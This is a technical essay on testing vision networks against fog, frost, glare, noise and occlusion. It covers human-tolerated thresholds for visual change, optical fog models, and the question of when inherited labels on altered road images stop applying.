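The tester chooses how much fog or darkness to add before people or software judge the generated image. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* proposes basing that choice on an experiment with people, under the rule that a change that doesn't affect a person's decision shouldn't affect the system's either. The experiment finds the greatest strength at which people still answer as well as they did on the original images. Strengths up to that limit make up the human-tolerated range. Within it, the tester can keep the old label, and a network that does worse than it did on the originals is at fault.

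### A scale for visual change

Software settings are a poor measure of how strong an alteration is. Turning up the brightness by a fixed amount makes objects in a bright photograph harder to see, but it can reveal objects in a dark one. The average squared difference between pixels is also a poor measure, because it doesn't match what people perceive. The researchers built their scale from two published image-quality scores, VSNR and VIF, which compare an altered image with its original.

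VSNR (visual signal-to-noise ratio) estimates whether people can see the change, and is infinite if they can't. VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much information a person can extract from the altered image, as a fraction of what they could extract from the original. Its statistical model treats an alteration as a weakening of the image's details plus random noise, and treats human vision as a source of further noise. A VIF of 1 means no information is lost, and a value above 1 means the alteration made the image clearer.

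The visual change between an original image *x* and its altered version *x′* is

$$\Delta_v(x, x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \mathrm{VSNR}(x,x') = \infty \text{ or } \mathrm{VIF}(x,x') > 1 \\ 1 - \mathrm{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The scale runs from 0, for a harmless change, to 1, for a change that removes all the original's visual information. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a photograph under three amounts of frost, which score 0.005, 0.71 and 0.96.

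### Two requirements for the network

Correctness-preservation requires the network to perform at least as well on altered images within the human-tolerated range as on the originals:

$$m(f, f^*, P_{t_c}) \ge m(f, f^*, P_X)$$

Here *f* is the network, *f\** gives the true labels, and *m* is a performance measure suited to the task, such as accuracy. $P_X$ stands for the original images and $P_{t_c}$ for altered images whose visual change is at most the threshold $t_c$. The tester must know the true label of every image to check this requirement.

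Prediction-preservation requires the network to keep the answers it gave on the originals:

$$s(f, P_{t_p}) \ge s(f, P_\varepsilon)$$

Here *s* is the share of image pairs on which the network gives the same answer before and after the alteration. $P_{t_p}$ contains the pairs with a visual change up to a second threshold, $t_p$, and $P_\varepsilon$ contains only the least altered pairs. The researchers compare against the least altered pairs because it might be impossible for a network never to change its answer. Their requirement needs no ground truth, so a tester can apply it to unlabelled road footage. A network that is consistently wrong can pass, as it can under the steering rule of Zhang and colleagues.

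The paper illustrates both requirements with ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, on three photographs and six brightened copies. ResNet50 classifies one of the three originals and two of the six copies correctly. Its accuracy is a third in both cases, so it satisfies correctness-preservation. It keeps its answer on all three of the least altered copies but on only five of the six overall, so it fails prediction-preservation. Correctness-preservation sets no minimum accuracy, so a network that does poorly on clear images can satisfy it by doing equally poorly on altered ones.

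### The experiment with people

The researchers started with 50 alterations from two software libraries. They kept the 45 that matched an entry in the hazard checklist, and of those, the 31 that could vary continuously in strength. They tested eight of these, each matching a different entry: contrast, brightness, defocus blur, frost, colour jitter, shifts in the red, green and blue values, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise (random speckle).

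About 2,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each saw an image for 200 milliseconds, then a patch of noise that limited further processing of the image in the brain, and answered "car" or "not car". For each alteration, the researchers made 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet photographs and collected five answers for every image. This gave 40,000 answers on altered images and 40,000 on originals. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph, so nobody could recognise an altered object from having just seen it clearly. The researchers repeated the experiment with four of the alterations on the much smaller photographs of CIFAR-10.

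Because of this design, prediction-preservation for people compares the answers of different people. Two people may disagree about a car in a clear photograph, which lowers the measured consistency even if the alteration has no effect. The comparison with barely altered pairs should correct for most of this, because the same disagreements affect those pairs too.

### From answers to a threshold

To find $t_c$, the researchers calculate the visual change of every pair and sort the pairs into groups that cover equal ranges of it. They fit a smooth curve through the results to reduce the effect of outliers. They then compare people's accuracy in each group with their accuracy on the originals using a one-sided binomial test, which gives the probability of seeing so few correct answers by chance if the alteration had not reduced accuracy. The threshold is the visual change at which the drop becomes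 statistically significant. The procedure for $t_p$ is the same but uses the share of unchanged answers.

Suppose people are right on 95% of the original images and give 200 answers for one group of altered images. If the alteration did no harm, they would get about 190 right. They would get 184 or fewer only about 4% of the time, so a score of 184 is a significant drop at the usual 5% level. A score of 185 is not, because they would get 185 or fewer about 8% of the time by chance.

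The paper's printed rule instead picks the first group in which the probability that performance is below the baseline is at least 0.05. Taken literally, this would end the range almost immediately, because even a harmless alteration leaves a fair chance that accuracy is slightly lower. The high published thresholds suggest that the researchers ran the usual test.

The table lists most of the thresholds. Up to $t_c$, people were about as accurate as on the originals, and up to $t_p$, their answers stayed about as consistent as on barely altered images.

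| Alteration | ImageNet $t_c$ | ImageNet $t_p$ | CIFAR-10 $t_c$ | CIFAR-10 $t_p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

The paper's text gives 0.80 and 0.86 for the two brightness thresholds, but its table gives 0.87 for both. A tester who set $t_c$ to 0.87 would keep the old label on some images that a threshold of 0.80 excludes.

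People could still recognise a car under defocus blur at a visual change of 0.98, when the image retained only 2% of its original information by the VIF estimate. Under colour jitter, their performance dropped at 0.48. Images with the same score can therefore differ in difficulty depending on the alteration, so a tester can't use a threshold measured for frost on darkened images.

On ImageNet, people's answers became less consistent at a contrast threshold of 0.28, but their accuracy held until 0.77. The task had two possible answers, so every changed answer either corrected a mistake or introduced one, and accuracy could hold only if these changes roughly cancelled out. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell before consistency did, so part of the difference between the thresholds may be chance.

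### Checking ResNet50 against the noise threshold

To check a network, the tester draws batches of original images at random, alters them within the range, and runs the network on both sets. The reliability distance is the network's score on the originals minus its score on the altered images, so a positive distance means that the network got worse. For prediction-preservation, the barely altered pairs take the place of the originals. Because the test uses a sample, the tester adds an allowance for uncertainty, and the network passes with 95% confidence only if

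$$\Delta + 1.645\,\sigma \le 0$$

where Δ is the estimated distance and σ its standard deviation.

For ResNet50 and Gaussian noise, the researchers used 200 batches of 50 images. Accuracy was 99.53% on the originals and 99.08% on the noisy images, a distance of 0.0045 with a standard deviation of 0.0061. Adding 1.645 standard deviations to the distance gives 0.0145, which is above zero, so the network fails correctness-preservation. For prediction-preservation, the distance was 0.0011 and the standard deviation 0.0045, which gives 0.0085, so the network fails that test too.

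None of the 13 networks in the study satisfied either requirement with 95% confidence. The researchers find this unsurprising because nobody had trained the networks on images covering the whole range that humans tolerate. But the test may also be too strict. If ResNet50 had made no mistakes on the noisy images, its distance would have been −0.0047. By a rough calculation, the uncertainty in its accuracy on the originals would still add about 0.006, so it would narrowly fail. The test would be easier to pass with a larger sample, or if the tester allowed a small fixed loss.

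Accuracy is also a weak measure for this task. If the test images came evenly from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, only about ten of which are cars, a network that never answered "car" would be right about 99% of the time. No amount of noise would change its answers or its accuracy.

The researchers also compared their method with ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, standard collections of altered images at five preset strengths, and concluded that it exposes weaknesses those collections miss. For example, the network RLAT ranks first of seven for JPEG compression on CIFAR-10-C but fifth on correctness-preservation under the new method, with accuracy falling by 4.8 points. But the same table shows that RLAT kept 97.7% of its answers over the same range of strengths. Accuracy can't fall by 4.8 points when only 2.3% of answers change, so at least one of these figures is probably an error.

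Comparing ImageNet-C with the range of alterations people tolerate helps find images whose old labels are doubtful. Some of its brightened images fall outside that range, so misclassifying one may not reflect a flaw in the network. ImageNet-C has the opposite problem for frost, Gaussian noise and defocus blur, where it stops well short of what people can tolerate.

### Visually continuous corruption

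The 2022 method tests people at each strength separately but pools all strengths up to the threshold when it tests the network. If a network handles light frost but fails near the limit, many easy images in the pool could therefore mask its failures. Shen and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, replaced the pass mark with a curve of accuracy against visual change from 0 to 1. They measure the area under the curve, which equals the average accuracy when every degree of visual change has equal weight. They call this visually continuous corruption robustness and calculate it for consistency as well as accuracy. The 2024 version of the visual-change measure uses only VIF.

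The experiment covered 14 alterations, including several kinds of blur and noise. The 7,718 participants sorted images into 16 categories, again after a 200-millisecond view, and gave about 70,000 answers on altered images and 50,000 on originals. A random guess among 16 categories is right about 6% of the time, compared with half the time when there are two.

Two further measures compare the network's curve with the human one. The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) is

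$$\text{HMRI} = 1 - \frac{A^{h>m}}{A^h}$$

where $A^h$ is the area under the human curve and $A^{h>m}$ is the area by which humans lead the network. An HMRI of 1 means that the network does at least as well as the average person at every strength. The Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) is the area by which the network leads humans, divided by the area under the network's own curve.

A standard ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 0.468 under glass blur and an HMRI of 0.569, which implies that people averaged about 0.82. After brief retraining on about 12,000 images, the network's average accuracy rose to 0.647 and its HMRI to 0.770. This suggests that part of the gap between the network and people comes from a lack of suitable training images.

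The researchers also measured how much of the visual-change scale each test set covered. They divided the scale into 40 steps and counted a step as covered if it held at least 20 images. For motion blur, ImageNet-C covered 33% of the scale and the new test images covered 97%. For frost, the figures were 44% and 100%. Gaps in coverage can change how networks rank. On ImageNet-C's noisy images, almost all of which have a visual change above 0.5, two versions of the NoisyMix network performed almost equally well, but one was clearly better over the full range.

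Shen and colleagues tested 21 networks and concluded that people outperform them by more than earlier studies had found, especially on blurred images. No network matched people's accuracy over the whole range of visual change. For Gaussian noise, three networks matched or beat people on consistency and were more accurate than people at visual changes above about 0.85.

The networks' lead over people at high noise is hard to interpret. Shen and colleagues score every answer against the seed's label, even where the alteration has removed nearly all the visual information. They think the best networks extract information that people miss, but a network might also guess a boat from a bluish background, and this scoring can't distinguish the two. MRSI therefore gives credit at the strengths where the old label is most doubtful. HMRI has less of this problem because it counts only the strengths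 at which people do better.

As an alteration gets stronger, people's accuracy falls slowly at first and then rapidly after a turning point. The curves for four kinds of noise were statistically indistinguishable, as were those for five kinds of blur. A tester with human results for one kind of noise could reuse them for another instead of running a new experiment. Most networks did better on uniform noise than on Gaussian noise, so their results aren't interchangeable.

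Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) report a different result for people and networks in *LAION-C*. They argue that web images used to train networks already include blur, noise and compression, so they invented six artificial distortions, such as replacing parts of a photograph with small unrelated pictures. In a laboratory, 19 people classified distorted images into 16 categories over 11,400 trials. The best network matched or beat the best person on most distortions, but people did better on the strongest version of one that breaks the image into bent vertical lines.

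Because of the LAION-C result, the general claim that people see better than networks through damaged images is out of date. The result doesn't refute the gap found by Shen and colleagues, because LAION-C contains no blur or frost and compares networks with the best person instead of the average one.

Li and colleagues also checked whether their distortions left enough information to identify the object. They retrained a large network on images with the same distortions, and its accuracy rose from 25% to 67% on images covered with small pictures and from 51% to 94% on the bent lines. The label could therefore often be recovered from the image, though Li and colleagues suspect that the network used cues that people don't. A tester who keeps the label whenever it can be recovered would allow stronger alterations than one who keeps it only when people can still see the object.

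### Is this particular pedestrian still visible?

A human-tolerated range describes an average over many images, but a safety test often concerns one object. In the example with 200 answers, five people looked at each of 40 images. Suppose the alteration makes two of those images unreadable. People who can't see the object still choose correctly between "car" and "not car" about half the time, so the expected score falls only from 190 to about 185. More often than not, this drop would not be significant, and the tester would keep the old labels on both images. A "cannot tell" option would reveal them, but participants didn't have one.

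The threshold also depends on how many people take part. With 50 answers in a group, a fall from 95% has to reach 88% to count as significant, while with 2,000 answers a fall to about 94% is enough. A smaller experiment therefore tends to produce a wider range of alterations for which the old labels appear safe, because its evidence is weaker. The researchers checked stability by drawing two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, and found that the fitted curves agreed with the curve for the full set. This is a mild test because both subsets are part of the full set.

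The visual-change score has a similar problem within a single image. Suppose glare covers a distant pedestrian who is 20 pixels wide and 50 pixels tall, about 0.05% of a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel frame. If the information were spread evenly over the image, erasing her would change the score by about 0.0005, far below every threshold in the table. The image would pass as almost unaltered, and the detector would fail the test for missing someone who is no longer visible.

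Fog causes a related error because it hides distant objects first. In a frame with a moderate overall score, a kerb a few metres away may be clear while a distant pavement is no longer visible. The thresholds come from photographs in which the car is usually the main subject, so they probably overstate how much fog can be added before a small, distant object disappears.

A tester could calculate the score only on a crop around the object, but the crop would have to include the object's surroundings. Sebastian, Abrams and Geisler (2017), in *Constrained sampling experiments reveal principles of detection in natural scenes*, measured how background properties affect people's ability to detect a target. They found that visibility can depend on the scene at and near the target's location, and on how uncertain the observer is about what to expect. The same strength of alteration may therefore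 hide a pedestrian in a dark coat against a hedge but leave her obvious against a white wall.

Shen and colleagues chose VIF because its mathematical definition makes clear that it suits alterations that amount locally to fading and added noise. Newer scores based on neural networks may handle more kinds of change, but their reliability depends on their training data in ways that are hard to predict. These reasons support the choice of VIF but do not solve the problem of small objects. Shen and colleagues accept that VIF limits the method to pixel-level changes and excludes geometric ones. They also say they aimed to measure the average case, which is reasonable for ranking networks but less so for deciding whether the label on a particular image still holds.

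### The 200-millisecond view

The researchers showed each image for 200 milliseconds to make the comparison with networks fair. A short view limits the feedback between brain areas that lets a person re-examine an image, and many networks process an image in a single forward pass. They acknowledge that, unlike the participants, the people who made the original labels could take as long as they needed.

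Short viewing times are better suited to comparing visual systems than to deciding whether a label still applies. A car that people miss in a fifth of a second may be obvious after two seconds, and its label would still be right. Longer viewing would probably extend the range of strengths at which the label holds for many alterations, although people would also do better on the original images, which could make a drop in accuracy easier to detect. Li and colleagues gave their participants 2.5 seconds per image and two more seconds to answer. The best networks still did as well as the best people, so time pressure alone can't explain the networks' results in that study.

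### Other datasets

The researchers say that a threshold applies only to the kind of images used in the experiment. The threshold for frost is 0.84 on ImageNet and 0.61 on the tiny CIFAR-10 photographs, and the threshold for JPEG compression is 0.94 on ImageNet and 0.60 on CIFAR-10. This is to be expected, since an image with few details becomes hard to recognize after losing only some of them. The researchers suggest that one set of human results could serve different collections of road images from the same area, if the cameras have the same resolution and quality. By the same reasoning, a tester who changes the camera may need a new experiment.

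They argue that the experiment takes little time, because 5,000 views of 0.2 seconds add up to 1,000 seconds per alteration, against about 600,000 seconds to label a typical training set. The 1,000 seconds excludes the time people spend answering and the time spent showing images to participants who fail the attention checks. The experiment still takes less time than labelling, but by less than a factor of 600.

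### Detection and road scenes

The original requirements apply in principle to detection, with a suitable performance measure, but the 2022 experiment tested only classification. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, extended the method by splitting detection into two tasks. One is localisation, which means finding where an object is, and the other is classifying the object once its location is known. For precision, the share of reported detections that are correct, the two parts multiply:

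$$\text{Precision}_{\text{detection}} = \text{Precision}_{\text{localisation}} \times \text{Precision}_{\text{classification given localisation}}$$

People do the two tasks separately and under time limits, and each task has its own requirement. A detector that satisfies both requirements also satisfies the one for detection as a whole, but a detector that passes overall may still fail one of the two.

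Scoring localisation and classification separately shows where a detector fails. Two detectors had the same overall score, an average precision of 0.39, for finding people in the everyday photographs of the PASCAL VOC data set. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first scored 0.77 for meeting the localisation requirement and 0.84 for meeting the classification requirement, while the second scored 0.81 and 0.73. A tester worried about missed pedestrians might prefer the second detector because it is better at locating objects.

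The code released with DecompoVision estimates a separate threshold for each object class and alteration, such as people in frost. These thresholds are more relevant to whether a pedestrian is still visible than a single threshold for a whole dataset. But a threshold for all people still averages over near and distant people, and the experiments covered only frost and brightness.

*Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) applies each alteration to road scenes at five preset intensities. Under Gaussian noise, the average overlap between a segmentation network's output and the correct labels fell from 0.66 to 0.43. In a separate test in one simulator, a driving-assistance system completed every run without noise and 86% of runs with it. These results show how much noise each system can tolerate, but not whether a person could still label the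 road.

*DRIVE-C* (2026) has 12 types of corruption at five severity levels and tests whether a model can predict a quality score that should fall as severity rises. The correlation between its baseline model's predictions and severity was strong for underexposure (0.77), moderate for fog, weak for snow (0.29) and defocus blur (0.12), and slightly negative for sensor noise. A model that can't put the levels in order is unlikely to find the level at which a pedestrian can no longer be seen.

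A requirement can also refer to one object at one distance. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) plots a detector's confidence in a stop sign as the car approaches, with a minimum confidence of 0.75 and a stopping distance of 25.55 metres. In its glare scenario, small changes in the height of the sun had a large effect on detection. A whole-image score would barely change if the glare affected only the area around the sign. The same kind of plot could show a human threshold, the distance at which people can first read the sign for each position of the sun.

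None of the three studies that measured human tolerance gives a threshold for the fogged street. The 2022 and 2024 experiments and DecompoVision all left out fog, rain, glare and objects that block the view. Frost is the nearest substitute, but its threshold comes from large cars in ImageNet photographs. A tester who wants to know when the pedestrian's label stops applying would have to show people road scenes with pedestrians at different distances and fit a separate curve for each distance.

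## Can one calculate when an object has vanished from the image?

For a generated image, the tester can often calculate whether the pedestrian at the far kerb is still visible, which can't be determined from the thresholds for whole images. The seed image shows how she and her surroundings look in clear air, a depth map gives the distance at each pixel, and the tester chose the fog. Nobody has all three pieces of information for an ordinary photograph of a foggy street.

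### How fog shrinks a difference

Most software that adds fog to photographs uses a standard optical model. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, applied it to Cityscapes, a collection of labelled photographs of city streets. At each pixel *x*, the foggy image is

$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + L\,(1 - t(x)), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta\, \ell(x)}$$

Here *R* is the clear image, *L* is the brightness of the fog, ℓ is the distance from the camera in metres, and β is the attenuation coefficient, which is larger for thicker fog. The transmission *t* is the share of an object's own light that reaches the camera, and light scattered by the fog makes up the rest.

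Suppose the pedestrian and the pavement around her are both at distance *d*. The fog adds the same amount of light to both, so this light cancels when the tester subtracts one pixel from the other:

$$I_{\text{pedestrian}} - I_{\text{pavement}} = (R_{\text{pedestrian}} - R_{\text{pavement}})\, e^{-\beta d}$$

Weather services define visibility with the same exponential. *Measurement of Visibility*, a chapter of the World Meteorological Organization's guide for observers, defines the meteorological optical range V as the length of air that reduces a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. Solving $e^{-\beta V} = 0.05$ gives $V = \ln 20 / \beta$, or about 3/β. Automatic weather stations measure this range, as the Met Office's *How we measure visibility* explains, so a tester can choose β to match a recorded fog.

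With β = 0.06 per metre, the visibility is 50 m. Let the pedestrian's coat have a grey level of 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, and let the pavement and the fog both have 200. The contrast in the last column is the difference divided by the brightness of the pavement.

| Distance | Transmission | Difference in grey levels | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 100% | 100 | 50% |
| 20 m | 30% | 30 | 15% |
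| 40 m | 9% | 9 | 4.5% |
| 60 m | 2.7% | 2.7 | 1.4% |
| 80 m | 0.8% | 0.8 | 0.4% |

If people need a contrast of 5% to see something, they can see her up to about 38 m. Between 38 m and 77 m, she still differs from the background by at least one grey level, which is too faint for people to see but can be detected by a program that reads the pixel values. Beyond 77 m the difference is less than one level, and rounding to whole numbers can erase it. At 80 m the coat's value is 199.2, which the file stores as 199, one level below the pavement's 200. If the fog's level had been 200.4, both would have been stored as 200. Beyond about 88 m the two values round to the same number even with the original fog level, and no program can recover her from those pixels.

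### A visibility of 50 m does not mean that people see 50 m

The 38 m limit depends on the pedestrian's coat and on the human contrast threshold. If $C_0$ is her contrast in clear air and ε is the smallest contrast a person can detect, she disappears from human view at

$$d = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{C_0}{\varepsilon}$$

This equals the official visibility only if $C_0$ is 20 times ε. A black object seen against the sky at the horizon has a contrast of 100%, so it meets this condition if the observer's threshold is 5%. A pedestrian whose coat is only 20 levels darker than the pavement has a clear-air contrast of 10%, and in the same fog her contrast drops below the 5% threshold at less than 12 m. WMO similarly notes that, for pilots, runway markings contrast much less with the ground than a dark object does with the sky.

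The threshold is uncertain as well. According to WMO, the physicist Koschmieder proposed 2% in 1924, and other proposals range from 0.77% to 6%, or even 20%. For the pedestrian in the table, a threshold of 20% gives a limit of 15 m, 2% gives 54 m, and 0.77% gives 70 m. An object that appears less than half a degree wide also vanishes at a shorter distance than a large one. An adult half a metre wide falls below that size at about 57 m, and a child 30 cm wide at 34 m.

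A tester therefore can't label an object as visible or not by comparing its distance with the official visibility. The tester can calculate the remaining contrast fairly accurately, but only an experiment with people can show how much contrast is needed to see the objects in the images being tested.

### What the worked example assumes

The example treats grey levels as proportional to light, but cameras normally store brightness on a curve that gives more levels to dark tones. If the software converts the stored values to light, applies the fog and converts them back, the differences in bright fog are smaller. With a typical curve (an exponent of 2.2), the difference is 6.6 levels instead of 9 at 40 m, and 2.0 instead of 2.7 at 60 m. The tester needs either to know which method the software uses or to measure the differences in the finished image.

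The example also leaves out noise, which a real camera adds after the light has passed through the fog. If the noise has a standard deviation of two levels, a difference of 2.7 levels is hard to detect in a single pixel. Averaging the 1,000 pixels of a pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 tall reduces the noise to about 0.06 levels, which makes the difference easy to detect. *Recovery Limits in Pointwise Degradation*, by Treibitz and Schechner, analyses this effect and finds that noise limits the finest detail recoverable from a hazy image. Technion, their university, describes the result as a tool for assessing whether an object of a given size, distance and brightness difference can be recovered.

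In generated fog, by contrast, the noise is already in the seed image, so the formula shrinks it along with everything else. Noise of two levels falls to about 0.05 levels at 60 m, leaving the pedestrian's faint trace on an almost perfectly smooth grey. A network could learn to detect such traces in generated images but have much more difficulty detecting them through a real camera, unless the tester adds fresh noise after the fog.

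Another assumption is that the pavement behind her is as far away as she is. Suppose instead that she wears a coat of level 60 and stands 20 m away, in front of a hedge of level 60 that is 100 m away. In clear air she blends into the hedge. In the fog the hedge fades to nearly 200 while her coat reaches only 158, so she stands out by 42 levels. Fog can therefore make an object easier to see, and multiplying the clear-air difference by the transmission would wrongly give zero. It is safer to compare her pixels with the surrounding pixels in the foggy image. If a simulator renders the scene, the tester can also render it without her and subtract one image from the other. If the two images are identical, she has left no trace.

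Finally, the formula assumes that the fog is even and the depth map is accurate. Sakaridis and colleagues had to repair the Cityscapes depth maps, which contained large holes and severe errors. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) reports that methods based on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, often leave distant areas free of fog because the laser doesn't reach that far. Mohamed and Huang instead estimate depth from the photograph with a neural network. If a depth map places a pedestrian at 30 m when she is at 40 m, the software leaves a difference of 16.5 levels instead of 9. The visibility label should follow the depth the software used, because that depth determined what the image shows.

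### Glare

Glare adds light to the image, and a sensor can only record light up to a maximum. If *G* is the added light at a pixel, and grey levels are again proportional to light, the recorded value is

$$I(x) = \min(255,\; R(x) + G(x))$$

If the same coat is at 100 and the pavement is at 200, adding 40 levels of glare raises them to 140 and 240. The difference is still 100, but the contrast falls from 50% to 42%. Adding 100 levels raises the coat to 200, but the pavement is capped at 255 instead of reaching 300, so the difference falls to 55. Once the glare reaches 155 levels, both pixels are at 255 and the difference is zero.

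Fog gradually reduces the difference between an object and its background, but saturation removes it completely, and neither averaging nor a better network can restore it. The tester can check for saturation by counting how many pixels in the object and its surroundings are at the maximum value. A dark coat against saturated pavement remains visible as a silhouette, so the object has vanished only when its own pixels are saturated too. The calculation doesn't need the object's depth if the glare comes from light scattered inside the lens or on the windscreen.

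The weak point is exposure. A real camera facing a low sun usually shortens its exposure, which darkens the whole image and can keep the pavement below maximum brightness, but shadows may lose detail. Software that adds glare to a finished photograph keeps the original exposure, so it may erase a pedestrian whom a real camera would have recorded, or keep one whom a real camera would have lost in shadow.

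### Occlusion and pixel counts

When one object blocks the view of another, the tester can calculate the blocked object's visible fraction by dividing the number of its pixels still showing by the number that would show if nothing stood in front. If the tester pastes a sign over 600 of a pedestrian's 1,000 pixels, her visible fraction is 0.4. The calculation needs her outline, since a box also contains background. The result is too high if something in the seed image already hid part of her, unless the tester has an outline of her whole body.

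An object can have a large visible fraction but few visible pixels, or the reverse. A distant pedestrian might cover only 90 pixels, and 40% of that is 36 pixels, which may be too few to recognise. Close to the camera she might cover 20,000 pixels, and 2% of that is 400, which could be only a sleeve. A tester should therefore record both the visible fraction and the pixel count.

Neither number accounts for fog or glare. Software that labels each pixel by the object it belongs to will still assign 400 pixels to a pedestrian even if fog has brought those pixels to within one grey level of the pavement. One remedy is to count only the unblocked pixels that also differ enough from their surroundings.

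*Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, 2026) used a pixel count as an oracle for whether an object was visible. A simulated robot looked for a named food item, such as a can of soup, behind an arc of 3 to 12 other items. The simulator counted the target's visible pixels, and the target was classed as visible if it had at least 40 in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The paper compared this result with the confidence score of Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for whatever a text prompt names, in 75 scenes for each number of items.

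| Items in front | Scenes with target visible | Mean confidence | Scenes where detector reported the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 0.40 | 95% |
| 6 | 100% | 0.39 | 97% |
| 9 | 67% | 0.39 | 95% |
| 12 | 12% | 0.40 | 92% |

The second column gives the share of scenes in which at least 40 pixels were showing, so the 12% isn't the visible fraction of a single can. The detector's confidence stayed the same because it was responding to other items that resembled the target. In the 12-item scenes where the target was hidden, the detector still reported it 91% of the time, and none of its boxes fell on the target.

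The flat score is specific to Grounding DINO. As the target disappeared, the average score fell from 0.12 to 0.04 for OWLv2 and from 0.25 to 0.05 for SAM 3. However, the share of their confident detections that landed on the target also fell, from 100% to 0%. In another layout, items arranged in a ring left about 209 of the target's pixels visible. Grounding DINO reported the target in every scene when the ring was small but in only about 40% when it was large. Its confidence therefore fell when the target was visible and stayed high when it was hidden.

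In street scenes, a detector is an unreliable way to determine whether a fogged pedestrian is still visible. If another person stands near her, the detector may report a pedestrian with high confidence, and the tester would wrongly conclude that she can be seen.

He also tested real video, counting a frame as occluded when the object's visible area fell below 30% of its usual size. Grounding DINO returned a detection for the object in 99% of the 138 occluded frames, but its box missed the object in 94% of those. He attributes the misses to other objects of the same kind. That can only be part of the explanation, because the object was the only one of its kind in 99 of the 138 frames, and the box still landed on it in just 8% of those. The overlap test may be hard to pass when little of the object is visible.

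The threshold of 40 pixels is a convention. He varied it from 20 to 160 and found the same pattern: moving the camera helped more as the clutter grew. That supports the conclusion about camera movement, but nobody judged whether 40 pixels are enough to recognise a soup can. As with contrast in fog, people still have to set the limit, even though a computer can measure the quantity exactly.

### What fog datasets do with the labels

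Sakaridis and colleagues added fog to the street photographs to make Foggy Cityscapes, whose images "automatically inherit" the labels of the clear originals. They made five versions, with β from 0.005 to 0.06 and visibility from 600 m down to 50 m. If a building 100 m away would differ from the fog by 100 levels in clear air, the difference is only 0.25 levels in the thickest fog, yet its pixels are still labelled "building". The score of a network trained only on clear images fell rapidly as the fog thickened. Because the labels were inherited, that drop includes both mistakes on things people could still see and failures to identify things that were no longer in the image.

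Copying the labels is reasonable in light fog. With β at 0.01, the setting used for most of the paper's training, the same building keeps 37 of its 100 levels. The labels become doubtful in the versions with thicker fog. Sakaridis and colleagues had calculated the distance to every pixel, so they could have marked where that happened.

More recent work on fog has mostly kept the practice. In *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection*, Venkatachalam, Islam and colleagues (2026) added fog to the KITTI road scenes at visibilities of 75, 50 and 30 m to test pedestrian detection, and scored the results against KITTI's own labels. The paper describes no step that removes or marks pedestrians hidden by the fog. At 30 m visibility, β is about 0.1, so a 100-level difference shrinks to 1.8 levels for an object 40 m away and 0.25 for one 60 m away.

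The camera detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 1, fell from 0.43 in clear air to 0.37 in the thickest fog. This small drop suggests that most of the pedestrians it could find were fairly close. The scores don't show how much of the drop came from pedestrians who were no longer visible, although one stated purpose of the fog levels was to find where perception begins to degrade. The system calculates a "context value" for each detection from the surrounding part of the image, and in the example shown, this value rises as the fog thickens. It uses the value to adjust how much weight it gives the camera and the lidar, but the labels stay the same.

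Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, come closer to a visibility label. They rendered about 133,000 frames in a driving simulator, each in clear air and in fog with visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m. A vehicle receives a box only if it is within 100 m and at least five points from a simulated lidar land on it, which excludes vehicles hidden behind other objects. But fog does not affect the lidar used for this check, so the boxes are the same in all four versions, even though Panwar and colleagues call the band from 50 to 100 m "unresolvable" in the densest fog.

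In Panwar and colleagues' tests, a detector trained on clear images had a mean average precision of 0.692 on clear images and 0.272 in the densest fog. The same type of detector scored 0.647 in that fog after training on it. It found 59% of the labelled vehicles, against 62% for the clear-weather detector on clear images. If the distant vehicles really were unresolvable, the fog-trained detector either compensated by finding more of the nearby vehicles or found traces too faint for people to see. Panwar and colleagues believe that training on fog teaches a detector to use the faint evidence that remains. This is possible, since a 100-level difference still leaves 1.1 levels at 75 m in a rendered image, but only a breakdown of the results by distance would show whether it happened. Half of the scenes are also set at night, when the assumption of constant fog brightness is generally invalid,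 as Sakaridis and colleagues point out.

In another experiment, Panwar and colleagues limited their 3D detectors to 40 m around the car because the lidar returned almost nothing beyond 36 m in dense fog. This appears to drop the most distant vehicles from the scoring at every fog density, including those at which the vehicles could still be visible to a camera.

One cannot tell from the name of a fog level what the fog hides. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) calls β = 0.06 "moderate", while Panwar and colleagues call it "dense". Testers who compare results across datasets should therefore compare the values of β.

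Some researchers keep labels for hidden objects on purpose. *Fog-FWL* (2026) contains lidar recordings made in fog, with object labels from about 100 frames of the same scene recorded before the fog was generated. Objects keep their labels even if their reflections are too weak to form a detectable peak. This suits the dataset's purpose of training software to recover objects hidden by fog. The same labels would be unfair in a test where a detector only has to find what a person could see, and how to score a detector on hidden objects is a separate decision.

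FogDrive supplies the clear image, the depth of every pixel and the fog setting for each frame, which is all a tester needs to mark the hidden vehicles. A tester could calculate the transmission for each box and store it with the label. In the densest fog, the transmission would be 30% for a car at 20 m and 1.1% for a car at 75 m.

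## What is the correct output for a part of the image nobody can make out?

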